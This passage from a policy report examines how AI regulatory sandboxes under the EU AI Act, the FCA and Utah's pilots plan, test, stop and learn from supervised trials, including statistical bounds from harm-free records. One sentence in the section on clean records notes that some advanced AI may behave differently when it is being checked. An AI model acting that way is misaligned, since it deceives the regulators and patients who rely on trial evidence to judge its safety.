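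A sandbox can show an authority that a rule is ambiguous even if the participants aren't typical of the industry, because one honest company that can't work out how to follow the rule is enough. But the authority can't use sandbox results to estimate how common a fault is or how well the industry as a whole obeys the law. For that it needs inspections, complaints and incident reports, which also cover companies that would never volunteer.

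The same problem affects claims about how much sandboxes help firms. If an authority admits the most promising third of its applicants and those firms later raise more money than the rest, some of the gap is due to differences that existed before they entered the sandbox.

Authorities can correct part of the bias by choosing participants deliberately. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, recommends in a policy brief that sandboxes set clear eligibility requirements to maximize regulatory learning. An authority could, for instance, reserve places for larger companies or for ordinary products in widespread use. But it would still be choosing among volunteers, and reserving many places for large companies would conflict with the priority for small ones.

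### Favouritism and capture

A company admitted to a sandbox gets expert help, often free, and in the EU some protection from fines. It can also tell investors that a regulator has examined its product. Competitors outside the sandbox get none of this, so they have reason to care how the authority chose. Goodwin's fear of political favours under the SANDBOX Act is an extreme version of this concern about selection.

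The question matters particularly in the EU, where the law restricts governments from subsidising selected companies. Under the new regulation's recitals, guidance and supervision in a sandbox are typically an exercise of public powers, not a commercial service, so they normally fall outside those restrictions. The same passage in Europalov's text requires transparent admission criteria, a fair process, limited time in the sandbox and wide sharing of the results. The subsidy rules may still apply if an authority also provides something that companies would normally buy, such as computing time.

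Published criteria help most against crude favouritism, because an official who admits a friend's unremarkable product has to explain in writing why it was innovative. The member states' new recommendation on sandboxes in general also calls for clear conditions for taking part. The Brussels Times reports that these could cover eligibility, liability, intellectual property and confidential information.

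Admitting firms in groups, or cohorts, adds another check. The FCA originally took applications in two rounds a year, so its staff could compare all the candidates at once and spot weak ones more easily. In August 2021 it began accepting applications at any time. This helps start-ups that might run out of money while waiting for the next round, but officials now judge each application without a fixed group to compare it with. The EU regulation's three-month limit works with either method, and Slovenia's public call could produce something close to a cohort.

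Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees, is harder to prevent and can happen even if the regulator chose those companies fairly. Officials spend months with a company's engineers, hear its account of why a rule is impractical, and want the project to succeed because the sandbox's reputation depends on it. The job applicants the software will reject are not at the meetings. The AI Act's instruction to favour innovation adds to the pressure to side with companies.

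The most practical safeguard in the EU regulation is to involve other authorities. A data-protection authority has to supervise any use of personal data, and bodies that protect fundamental rights should take part where a project touches their field. Their officials have less invested in the sandbox's success. The recitals also suggest involving civil society groups "where appropriate" and say that an independent body may evaluate the sandboxes. But an authority that has grown too close to its participants can easily decide that outside groups are not appropriate.

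Publishing the results would help more. If AKOS told the Ljubljana company how much control recruiters must have and then published the answer, competitors could rely on the same interpretation and trade unions could object if they thought it too lenient. But under the AI Act an authority can publish its exit report only if the participant agrees, and a company that has obtained a lenient interpretation has little reason to share it.

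## Testing under supervision

Once AKOS has admitted the Ljubljana company, the two have to agree on a written sandbox plan that sets out what will happen in the sandbox. The company should read the plan closely, because its protection from fines depends on following it. Precise wording also helps AKOS, because a promise to test "on a limited scale" is hard to enforce.

### The sandbox plan, item by item

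The European Commission's December 2025 draft of the implementing regulation listed seven items for every plan. The recitals of the adopted version, which Europalov reproduces, describe the plan similarly and add that it should state what support the authority will give.

The plan begins with basic facts about the company and its system, then sets out the project's objectives and activities. For the Ljubljana company, a useful objective would be "find out how much control recruiters need over the ranking, and show that they can use it", because someone can judge at the end whether the company has done it. "Find out whether our product complies with the AI Act" would be too broad.

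The plan must then list the relevant legal requirements, which here would include human oversight and probably accuracy. Under the draft, participants stay responsible for complying with any EU law that no authority supervises in the sandbox, so omitting a requirement from the list can be expensive. The plan must also indicate whether the system processes personal data and whether the data-protection authority needs to be involved. Both apply here because job applications are full of personal data.

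The draft asked for safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents only where the risks made them necessary. AKOS could accept something brief while the company works with old, anonymised applications, but should ask for much more once the software ranks job seekers. Article 57 of the Act became stricter when it was amended in 2026 and now requires the parties to ensure that appropriate safeguards are in place, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

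Springlex's *Supervision of testing in real world conditions by market surveillance authorities* includes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment. It also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A hiring program that ranks women lower because they are women could be a serious incident under the last category.

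Every plan needs a timeline with an end date. Under the draft, a project's length depends on the authority's capacity, the project's complexity and how much of the conformity assessment it covers, which is the procedure a provider uses to show that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it. The two sides can extend the project if they have a good reason and agree at least 30 days before the planned end. They can also change the plan during the project, but only if both agree.

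If the company wants to try its software on real applicants, it also needs a real-world testing plan, which becomes part of the sandbox plan. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* defines this as a document that describes the test's objectives, methods, location, participants and duration, and how the company will run and monitor it. The Ljubljana company might propose an eight-week test in two offices of one recruitment agency, with at most 400 applicants for warehouse jobs and a recruiter reading every application that the software ranks near the bottom.

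Under the 2024 text of Article 76, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a sandbox authority can let participants depart from two of the conditions for such tests. One normally limits a test to six months, with a possible extension of another six. The other requires appropriate protection for people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability. The first exception is easy to defend, since some products need more than a year of testing. The second is harder to justify, and an authority that allows it should write into the plan what will protect those people instead.

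Europalov's text allows real-world tests of AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, with the additional involvement of the authority for that sector. AI in another group of products, including cars and aircraft, can be tested this way only to the extent that lawmakers have written the AI Act's requirements into the rules for those products.

### From a legal duty to a measurable test

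The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but doesn't give a number, so somebody has to turn that requirement into a test with pass and fail criteria.

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), by Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology and the University of Luxembourg, proposes dividing a sandbox project into 29 activities, from the first call to a helpdesk to monitoring after the product is on sale. It also separates controls from tests. A control is a safeguard that the provider should already have, such as a risk-management procedure or rules for handling data, and the authority inspects whether it exists and makes sense. A test is an experiment on the system or its data, usually run by outside technical experts. A regulator can inspect controls with its own staff but has to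 hire or contract experts for tests.

Testing has six steps, which Buscemi and colleagues take from a method developed at RISE, a Swedish research institute. The company and the experts first decide what they want to find out. The experts then choose suitable tests and link each one to a standard or a published method. Once the data and software are set up, the experts run the tests or guide the company in running them. Finally, the experts write up the results for the authority.

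Here is how this could work for the Ljubljana company, with invented numbers. To test accuracy, the experts take 500 old applications and ask experienced recruiters to pick the best 50 without seeing the software's ranking. The software passes if at least 40 of those 50 are also in its own top 50. The experts repeat the calculation for men and women separately, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. (Even then the test has a weakness, since software that agrees with recruiters will also share their prejudices.)

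Robustness means that a system keeps working when its input varies or contains errors. To test this, the experts could change the layout, file format and wording of the same 500 applications, but not the qualifications, and count how many people move on or off the shortlist. If more than ten do, the software is reacting to things that shouldn't matter.

Human oversight is harder to measure because the test has to include the humans. The experts could give recruiters 200 ranked lists, plant an error in 20 of them, such as a well-qualified applicant at the very bottom, and count how many errors the recruiters find and correct. If they correct only five, there is very little oversight, even though the product has an override button. Buscemi and colleagues list procedures for human oversight among the controls that an authority inspects, but an inspection alone would confirm that the button exists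 without showing that recruiters miss most of the errors.

These pass marks are the weak point of the method. When the paper appeared, there were no official technical guidelines or harmonised standards (common European standards for meeting a law's requirements), so experts had to choose them from the research literature. The company also helps set the objectives and may run the tests itself. This is sensible for a small firm that knows its product best, but it gives the firm a say in what counts as passing. The simplest protection is to put the pass marks in the sandbox plan before anyone sees a result.

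An authority also has to know that it is seeing all the results. Suppose a faulty system has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. A company that runs the test 12 times has a 93% chance of getting at least one pass, and it could send the authority only a passing result.

Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, built a platform in Finland whose records would make this harder to hide. No regulator takes part, so it is a testbed rather than a regulatory sandbox, but a supervisor needs much the same records. The team built it because they saw that companies' early AI trials are often informal and vary between teams, which makes the results hard to compare or reuse. They showed an early version to senior technical staff at three companies in interviews of about an hour, then revised it in meetings every two weeks with DIMECC, the project's coordinator.

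Every request to an AI model on this platform first goes through a layer that checks who is asking and what they may do. A separate layer runs the model. The platform keeps each organisation's work apart from the others'. It logs users' actions, the experiments they run and the data they open, and it stores approvals with the results as part of the evidence. An authority with access to such a log could see failed runs as well as successful ones.

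Three companies are a small basis for a general design, and some of the more detailed tracing was still being planned. But the code is open source, so an authority could try it without writing its own. The adopted EU regulation also encourages authorities to offer testing infrastructure or refer companies to it. The EU already funds Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where companies can try out AI for a particular sector, and an authority can supervise a project there. A small agency like AKOS will probably need that help.

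### The FCA's two schemes for AI

The FCA has one scheme for laboratory work and another for live trials. It announced the first, the Supercharged Sandbox, with the chipmaker Nvidia in June 2025. The scheme builds on the FCA's Digital Sandbox and is meant for firms still exploring an idea. They get computing power, data sets and technical help but do not test anything on real customers, so the scheme is mainly a testbed.

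When no customers are involved, a firm can let its model fail hundreds of times without anybody losing money, and the FCA doesn't have to negotiate customer safeguards. But the firm learns only how its model handles the data it was given. If a chatbot that advises people in debt answers every prepared question correctly, the firm still won't know what happens when a real customer forgets to mention a loan, or misreads the answer and stops paying the wrong bill.

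AI Live Testing is for firms that are nearly ready to use a system with British customers. The FCA designed it partly for firms that had a working prototype but were hesitating to launch it. Each firm brings its own system and works with FCA staff and the technical company Advai to decide how to evaluate it and what to monitor once customers are using it. Besides the model, they examine things such as the people who oversee it and the checks on its inputs and outputs. The FCA's ordinary rules still apply.

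The first group of firms, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. European sandboxes give priority to small companies, so authorities there may see few participants of this size. Tests at a large bank can support firmer conclusions about rare harms, because the bank can collect thousands of cases in a few weeks, while a start-up with 200 customers can't.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

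Utah shows how a regulator can allow an AI system into live use and remove human checks in stages. Its first prescribing pilot, with Doctronic, covers about 190 common medicines. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot excludes painkillers, injectable medicines and ADHD drugs.

The system follows rules that clinicians wrote and regulators approved. According to PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff*, the rules cover the type of medicine, how long and how regularly the patient has taken it, and warning signs such as a bad reaction or a missed follow-up appointment. The system logs all its decisions, so regulators can check them later.

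Doctors review the system's output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, as Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* explains. Checks on patients' identity and existing prescriptions continue in every phase, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The state said it would measure safety outcomes, how quickly patients get refills, whether they take their medicine, how satisfied they are and costs, MeriTalk SLG reported.

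In April 2026, Utah approved a second pilot, with tighter limits, that lets a system from Legion Health renew psychiatric medicines. According to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, patients must be stable and already have a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist, among other conditions. The system may not change a dose.

In Utah's acne pilot with Nolla Health, the AI issues new prescriptions, so it cannot rely on a doctor's earlier decision that the patient needs the medicine, as a renewal system does. Utah made up for this by limiting the pilot to one condition and a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an October 2026 article in Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards,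 and from then on checks only a weekly sample.

The physician protects patients less directly at each stage. A physician who has to approve a prescription can stop a bad one, but a physician who reviews it later can only phone the patient, who may already have been harmed. Under weekly sampling, no physician will review most patients' prescriptions, so the physician's main job is to notice if the system is getting worse. Whether 100 and 500 are sensible points for reducing supervision depends on how strong the evidence from a clean record is.

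### What a clean record can prove

Even if Nolla's system harms none of the first 100 patients, its true rate of harm could still be well above zero. A system that harms an average of one patient in 100 has a 37% chance of harming none of the first 100.

If each patient has the same chance *p* of coming to harm, and the cases are independent, the chance that *n* patients in a row are unharmed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest plausible rate, called the 95% upper bound, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. At any higher rate, a run with no harm would happen less than one time in 20. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

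| Cases without harm | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | End of Nolla's first stage |
| 250 | 1.2% | End of Doctronic's first stage |
| 500 | 0.6% | End of Nolla's second stage |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | End of Doctronic's second stage |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | Needed to rule out a rare harm |

For acne creams, 500 cases without harm may be enough, because a harm rate below 0.6% is probably acceptable if the worst likely outcome is a rash that clears up when the patient stops the treatment. Doctronic renews medicines for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, where a mistake can put someone in hospital. At a harm rate of 0.24%, 100,000 renewals would harm 240 people. The true rate may be far lower, and doctors make mistakes with renewals too, but 1,250 patients are too few to show whether Doctronic's rate is acceptable.

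Weekly sampling adds to the evidence slowly. If a physician checked 50 prescriptions a week, it would take more than 11 years to reach 30,000. Utah's agreements can last at most three years, which would yield about 7,800 checked prescriptions and a bound of roughly 1 in 2,600. To rule out rarer harms, the state would have to track outcomes for all patients, not just those in the sample, for example through hospital records.

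The calculation also depends on assumptions that can easily fail in a real trial. The cases have to be independent, but the same software serves every patient, so one fault can affect many of them in the same week. The rate has to stay the same, so if the company updates its model after the 400th patient, strictly speaking the count starts again. And the system has to behave the same way whether or not anyone is checking, which is doubtful for some advanced AI.

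The patients in the trial also have to resemble those who come later. If only 50 of Nolla's first 500 patients have a second skin condition, the bound for such patients is 6%, ten times the bound for all 500. A regulator that wants to protect a small group has to recruit enough of its members or keep requiring a doctor's approval for them.

The upper bound on the rate of harm holds only if every case is noticed and reported. If reviewers and patients together report only half of all cases, the bound after 500 patients doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%. Missed cases are a particular worry when a side effect appears months later, because the patient may not connect it with the prescription.

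The bound also depends on what the state counts as harm. During Nolla's first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription, so 100 unharmed patients are evidence about the physician and the AI together. To learn about the AI alone from this stage, the state has to count the prescriptions that would have done harm if the physician had not stepped in. If it counts only actual injuries, the evidence about the AI alone comes from the 400 patients in the second stage, and the bound is 0.75% instead of 0.6%.

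The rule of three works only when there are no failures, and a stricter definition of failure may produce some. If the state counted the 9% of Doctronic's recommendations on which physicians wanted more information as failures, it could not use the rule, but it could estimate the failure rate directly. The results would still be useful after one harmful case in 500, which would raise the upper bound from 0.6% to about 0.95%. The state should define failure and set its limit before the trial starts, or it will be tempted to explain away the first bad case.

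### When a test has to stop

It is not entirely clear whether European authorities must suspend a dangerous test or only have the power to do so. newmoney reports that under the new regulation, authorities must suspend a project if testing reveals serious and irreparable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 57 of the AI Act only gives them the power to suspend it, and the Commission's 2025 draft also used the word "may".

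In practice the difference is probably small, since the Act doesn't let an authority leave a significant risk in place. The authority has more discretion earlier, when it decides whether a risk is significant and whether the company's fix is good enough.

The draft also allowed suspension if a participant asked for it and gave reasons, or if an authority found that the participant had broken the conditions in the sandbox plan. With a limit of 400 applicants in the plan, AKOS would have to show only that the Ljubljana company had ranked a 401st, not that anyone was in danger. It would still have to give the AI Office its reasons.

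When a serious incident happens in a real-world test, the provider is supposed to act before the authority does. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* sets out the duty as it stood in the 2024 Act. The provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with the law, and must immediately reduce the danger. If it can't, it must suspend the test until it can, or end the test.

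This relies heavily on companies to report problems that could end their own trials, so the Act gives authorities other ways to find out. They can demand information and carry out unannounced inspections, on site or remotely. They can also suspend, end or require changes to a real-world test after any third party, such as a patient, trade union or competitor, informs them of a serious incident.

Outsiders, however, can report only what they can see. A patient can notice a bad rash, but a woman whom the software ranks 300th can't see where it ranked equally qualified men, so she has nothing to report. This kind of harm is visible only in figures for the whole group. Every week, the Ljubljana company could send AKOS the percentages of male and female applicants it shortlists, and the plan could require it to stop using the ranking if the rate for women fell below 80% of the rate for men. (US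 employment regulators use the same ratio as a rough warning sign of discrimination.) With only 400 applicants, the ratio would sometimes fall below 80% by chance, but the resulting delay of a few days would be a minor drawback.

Sampling can miss a problem for some time. Suppose Nolla's system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 50 of them, and a software update causes 1% of prescriptions to be harmful. The first week's sample has only about a 40% chance of including a harmful one. After four weeks the chance is 87%, but by then about 40 patients have received a harmful prescription. Checking several hundred prescriptions in the week after each update would find the fault much sooner. With a complete log, the company could then trace and warn the other patients.

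Stopping a test can also do harm. Someone who relies on Doctronic for blood-pressure tablets may run out if the state switches the system off. The terms of a medical trial should therefore name a doctor or clinic with enough staff to take over its patients at short notice.

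## Leaving the sandbox and turning results into rules

Under the AI Act, when the Ljubljana company's project ends, AKOS must give it an exit report on the work, the results and the lessons. The company can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Neither document gives the company permission to sell its software.

### What a participant takes away

Under the European Commission's 2025 draft, the written proof lists the activities carried out and the legal requirements examined, and confirms whether the project was completed. The longer exit report adds the main legal questions and how the authority and the company resolved them, any serious incidents, and practices that other companies could copy. The draft gave authorities two months to deliver the exit report.

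Providers may use these documents as evidence in a conformity assessment or when a market surveillance authority investigates them, according to the text of the Act published by the compliance company Prighter. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that assess certain products before sale) must take the documents "positively into account" and speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". But according to the new regulation's recitals on Europalov, leaving a sandbox does not count as approval or create a presumption that the system meets the Act's requirements.

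How much this helps depends on the product. A notified body assessing a medical device might accept the sandbox's robustness tests instead of repeating them, which could save months. But makers of recruitment software normally carry out the Act's conformity assessment themselves, so the Ljubljana company has no outside assessment to speed up. Its exit report would be useful mainly if an inspector or a cautious customer later asked for evidence.

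The report could also help the inspector. Under the draft, a sandbox authority must give market surveillance authorities further information about a former participant's system on request. If recruiters missed 15 of the 20 errors planted in the company's rankings, that result would stay on record.

Leaving is riskier for a company that depends on a waiver. The Ljubljana company had to follow the law throughout, so it can carry on. Doctronic's chatbot can authorise prescription renewals only while its agreement with Utah lasts, which is three years at most. If the state hasn't changed the underlying rules by then, even a successful service has to stop or bring the doctors back. The EU member states' recent recommendation on sandboxes addresses this problem by suggesting that national rules cover an exit strategy for putting a product on the market after testing, according to The Brussels Times.

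### Should success count as approval?

If a system has a presumption of conformity, authorities must treat it as meeting the law unless they can show that it doesn't. Under the AI Act, providers can get this presumption by following harmonised standards. In its June 2023 negotiating position, the European Parliament proposed extending it to systems leaving a sandbox, but only for the requirements assessed there. The final Act did not include this extension.

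The case for a presumption is that, without one, companies may have too little reason to join a sandbox. A participant spends months of staff time and shows its product's weaknesses to an authority. It must then still complete its conformity assessment, and another authority may disagree with the advice it received. A private consultant could offer similar advice in confidence. If enough companies stay away for these reasons, the sandbox stays empty and the regulator learns nothing. Marcelin cites work by Claudio Novelli and colleagues that treats the exit route, including a streamlined conformity assessment, as one of the things designers must balance to attract innovators while ensuring compliance.

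The main argument against a presumption is that it would bind regulators to the results of a short trial. Even if the Ljubljana company's software treated all 400 applicants in its test fairly, by the rule of three it could still treat up to 0.75% of applicants unfairly. On a job site with a million applications a year, that would be up to 7,500 applications. The company might also change its software a month after leaving. An authority that had advised the company for half a year would also, in effect, be certifying its own advice.

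Parliament's narrower proposal would have avoided some of these problems, and lawmakers could have limited it further to the exact version of the system tested. But the authority would have had to test each requirement as thoroughly as a certifier would. The reward was meant to attract companies to sandboxes, but this extra work could reduce the number of places available. An office that manages four projects a year might manage only two.

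Spain's sandbox received 44 applications for at most 12 places, although the Act offered participants no presumption of conformity. This suggests that a small sandbox can fill up without that reward. However, Spain's was the first such sandbox in the EU, and the publicity may have attracted companies that would not apply to a later one.

Lawmakers were probably right to leave the presumption out, but "to a reasonable extent" is too vague to be much of a reward. The European Artificial Intelligence Board could specify which sandbox tests notified bodies should accept without repeating, provided the software hasn't changed and the authority saw every result. The new regulation already encourages authorities to involve notified bodies during a project, as long as this doesn't compromise their work, and a notified body that has watched a test has less reason to demand another.

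### From one trial to a rule

Suppose the Ljubljana company's recruiters catch only 5 of 20 planted errors when the software shows them a score, but 15 when it also shows the reasons for the score. AKOS records this in the exit report and, if the company agrees, publishes the report. AKOS could then issue guidance advising every maker of recruitment software to show reasons. If authorities elsewhere found the same, European standards bodies could write a test for it into a harmonised standard. Lawmakers would need to amend the Act only if it prevented these steps.

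Each further step in turning sandbox results into rules affects more companies and so needs more evidence. One trial can show that a rule is unclear, but a trial in two offices of one recruitment agency is a poor basis for a European standard.

Several authorities have completed the early steps. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, ran the second phase of its AI sandbox from April 2025 to May 2026. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* describes seven case studies and recommends changes to the rules for AI medical devices. It states that it is not formal guidance, so manufacturers can learn from the findings but can't rely on them as the regulator's position.

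In Germany, the Federal Network Agency, the federal data-protection commissioner and the state of Hesse piloted a sandbox before the law required one. The final report from Hesse's digital ministry (Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation des Landes Hessen, 2026) includes recommendations from ZEVEDI, a research centre in the state. In its report on the pilot, ZEVEDI (2026) lists regulatory learning, testing and promoting innovation as functions of a sandbox, and leaves open which of them will define sandboxes under the AI Act. The answer will affect how much other companies learn, because an authority that sees its job mainly as helping participants will put little effort into writing up lessons for everyone else.

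*Testbed Europe* (2026), published on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, describes the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and argues that this makes the Act less stable. Divissenko is more hopeful, and sees the Commission's proposal for common sandbox principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. A company that has just redesigned its product to follow last year's guidance has good reason to dislike this year's revision. But a vague requirement isn't stable either if every authority interprets it differently. Companies can also plan for revisions that come on a fixed schedule.

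### Where the chain breaks

The process can stop at publication because the participant can veto the release of its exit report. Under Article 57, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, even the Commission and the Board need the company's agreement to read the report. If the Ljubljana company kept its report private, a recruitment company in Portugal could spend months on a question that AKOS had already answered.

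Authorities have to protect a company's secrets, such as its training data or the weights a ranking program gives to different qualifications. But how much control a recruiter needs over a ranking is a legal question, and AKOS could usually publish its answer without revealing how the software works.

The Commission's draft let authorities publish key findings from an exit report without the confidential parts, and presumed that they could disclose anything the sandbox plan hadn't marked as confidential. But the company marks information as confidential when it agrees on the plan, before it knows the results, so a careful lawyer would mark almost everything.

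The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, found the draft unclear about when authorities could publish key findings. In its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* of 6 March 2026, it asked whether they could do so only when the participant had refused to publish the full report. If so, the provision would let authorities bypass a company's veto, and companies should know this before they join. The EDPS also noted that the draft required authorities to publish their annual reports, whereas the Act lets them publish abstracts instead. An abstract could give the number of projects but omit a legal question they had left unresolved.

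Letting companies decide whether to publish also distorts what the public sees. Suppose ten projects succeed and ten fail, and companies publish eight of the successes but only two of the failures. Readers would see an 80% success rate when the true rate was 50%, and they would miss eight failures that they would probably have learned more from than the successes.

Findings can also fail to reach the authority that could use them. AKOS can't issue official guidance on privacy law, so a privacy finding is useful to other companies only if the data-protection authority takes it up. The EDPS pointed out that the Act lets authorities protecting fundamental rights request documents from AI authorities, but gives no explicit guidance on when AI authorities should consult them. It asked the Commission to clarify this for sandboxes. It also suggested organising some sandboxes around a technology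 instead of a sector. For example, a bank's findings about why language models invent facts could be just as useful to a hospital.

Someone still has to act on a finding after it is published. The draft allowed voluntary follow-up between authorities and former participants, and the adopted regulation calls for the Board and the Commission to evaluate the sandboxes together, including the lessons learned. But evaluating a sandbox does not itself change a rule, and neither provision requires anyone to respond to recommendations in exit reports. A simple remedy would be to name the body responsible for each recommendation and give that body six months to accept the recommendation, reject it or say what further evidence it needs.

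### Spain's sandbox and its 16 guides

In November 2023, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, Spain's government was working with the Commission on a sandbox to test them, according to the Spanish trade site ESMARTCITY (2023). Royal Decree 817/2023 provided the legal basis. The law firm ECIJA (2024) reports that a resolution of 20 December 2024 opened the first call for applications.

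The call closed on 30 January 2025. In *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025), Spain's digital ministry named the 12 systems it had provisionally selected. It had aimed for a varied group to see what the Act meant in different high-risk sectors.

| Field | Systems selected |
|---|---|
| Essential services | Credit scoring from bank transactions (Dedomena); processing transcripts of emergency calls in Galicia (a regional research foundation) |
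| Biometrics | Age checks at vending machines (Veridas); face recognition in crowds (Herta Security) |
| Employment | Ranking applicants on the job site InfoJobs (Adevinta); matching freelancers with projects (Shakers) |
| Critical infrastructure | Detecting incidents on transport networks (Imotion Analytics); protecting data traffic in electricity distribution (Loradix) |
| Machinery | Answering operators' questions about work instructions (Airbus) |
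| Medical devices | Helping people with sleep problems (Bit&Brain); monitoring patients by telephone (Tucuvi) |
| Laboratory diagnostics | Estimating the risk of metabolic diseases (Made of Genes) |

Airbus built its assistant on Google's Gemini, a general-purpose model, but the sandbox examined the assistant as a system with a single purpose.

Work started in April 2025. The participants first received training and advice on their obligations, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally received help with compliance. A group of technical advisers answered their questions. In its manual for the compliance checklists, AESIA calls the project a "theoretical" test environment that focused on training, support and advice. A project like this can show which requirements companies misunderstand and which documents they struggle to produce. It is much less likely to show how often recruiters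 catch a bad ranking, because measuring that requires a test with recruiters.

The ministry marked the end of the sandbox with an event on 12 June 2026 (*El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial*, 2026). Eleven of the 12 systems had completed the programme, and their makers received diplomas. The announcement gives no reason for the twelfth system's departure, which other companies could have learned from.

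The main product was a set of 16 guides that AESIA published in December 2025. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes guides 3 to 15 as detailed technical guidance on high-risk systems, including risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and incident reporting. The last guide explains how to use checklists to measure compliance, find gaps and plan how to close them. The guides are not binding, and AESIA meant them for use until harmonised standards arrive.

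The guides add practical detail, such as checklists and templates, for requirements that the Act states in a sentence or two, but they do not create new obligations. The detail is valuable for a 30-person company that has no compliance department and no official standard to follow.

It is harder to say how much of the guides' content came from the trials. AESIA (2025) attributes the guides to the "work, learning and experience" of the sandbox, and the ministry later said that the sandbox had both produced and improved them. But they came out eight months into the work and six months before the closing event, so any lessons from the last months have to wait for a revision. The examples of high-risk systems throughout the guides are also hypothetical, which protects the participants' secrets. The Ljubljana company can learn from them what AESIA recommends, but not what happened when a real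 company tried it, such as how much control recruiters using the InfoJobs ranking turned out to need.

The sandbox probably shaped the guides, since officials who spend months answering companies' questions learn which explanations don't work. AESIA could let outsiders check this by adding a short note to each revised recommendation on how many participants had the problem and what solved it, without naming them.

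The ministry said in April 2025 that one purpose of the guides was to influence European rules, but they have had little time to do so. So far, European rules seem more likely to shape the guides, since AESIA plans to revise them to match European standards and guidelines. Language was an obstacle at first, because the guides were available only in Spanish when the legal blog Inside Privacy described them. The new EU regulation suggests that authorities publish exit reports in a language many foreign providers understand, and it would make sense to do the same with guides.

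The clearest link between the sandbox and new law is a provision on sandboxes in an AI bill that the Spanish government approved on 26 May 2026. It would let market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities (which oversee notified bodies) create more sandboxes in their own sectors. The authorities that set policy for the sector and those responsible for the fundamental rights concerned would have to take part. This could fix part of the follow-up problem, because the officials able to change a rule would see firsthand where it caused trouble.

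### Utah's chatbot law

Utah turned its AI office's work into binding law much faster. The office opened in July 2024 and chose mental health as its first subject. It studied chatbots that offer emotional support, consulted people in the field and negotiated the agreement with ElizaChat. In March 2025 the governor signed House Bill 452, a law on mental-health chatbots that drew on this work and took effect that May.

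The law requires a chatbot to tell users clearly that it is an AI before they first use it, again after a week without use, and whenever they ask. With narrow exceptions, the supplier may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or what they type, and it may not use their messages to target advertising. Fines can reach $2,500 per violation. The law also gives a supplier a legal defence if it has written a detailed safety policy, filed it with the state and followed it. The policy must cover matters such as the involvement of licensed therapists and regular testing. Any supplier can therefore get some protection in return for safeguards, an arrangement that ElizaChat had to negotiate individually.

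Utah based these rules on the office's research and consultations, and perhaps on what the office learned while negotiating with ElizaChat. The rules couldn't have come from a completed trial, because mitigation agreements run for 12 months and the office was only eight months old when the governor signed the bill. Legislating without trial results may have been reasonable, since a year of data isn't necessary to decide that a company shouldn't pass a chatbot off as a therapist or sell what a distressed teenager tells it.

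Utah could move quickly partly because its law requires the AI office to report to a legislative committee every year on what it has learned and to recommend legislation. The legislature also meets every winter. Under the EU system, a similar finding might have to pass from a national authority to the Board and then to a standards body, and the company can withhold the exit report at the start.

Legislating so early leaves some of the law's assumptions untested, such as the assumption that reminding people they are talking to a machine protects them. A trial like ElizaChat's could test this by showing some pupils more frequent reminders than others and comparing how many in each group accept an offer to speak to a human therapist.

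## What studies of financial sandboxes found

Utah passed its chatbot law before any trial had finished, but financial sandboxes have run long enough for economists to study what happened to the firms in them. Most of this research covers the FCA's sandbox in Britain and measures how much money participants raised. Researchers know much less about what happened to customers or whether sandboxes make regulators better at their jobs.

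### The FCA's own figures

The FCA's 2017 report on the first year of its sandbox was encouraging. Three quarters of the firms in the first cohort completed their tests, and about 90% of those then prepared a wider launch. At least 40% received investment during or after the test. About a third of the firms that tested changed their business model significantly because of what they learned. One firm ended its test under its exit plan because too few customers wanted the product.

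The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) compared sandbox participants with rejected applicants. Of the firms that tested in the first cohort, 76% were still active in the UK about two years later, compared with 57% of the rejected applicants. Insurance intermediaries and payments firms in the sandbox also received licence decisions in about 60% of the usual time, although this figure excludes the weeks of help they received before applying.

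The FCA chose its participants, so much of the gap in survival may have nothing to do with the sandbox. The 76% also covers only firms that reached testing. The FCA acknowledged that it could not know how any firm would have done without its help.

### Comparing early entrants with later ones

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) avoids part of this problem by comparing firms that had entered the FCA's sandbox with firms that would enter later. The FCA eventually accepted all of them, so they should resemble each other more than accepted and rejected applicants do. Three of the four economists who wrote the paper were at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

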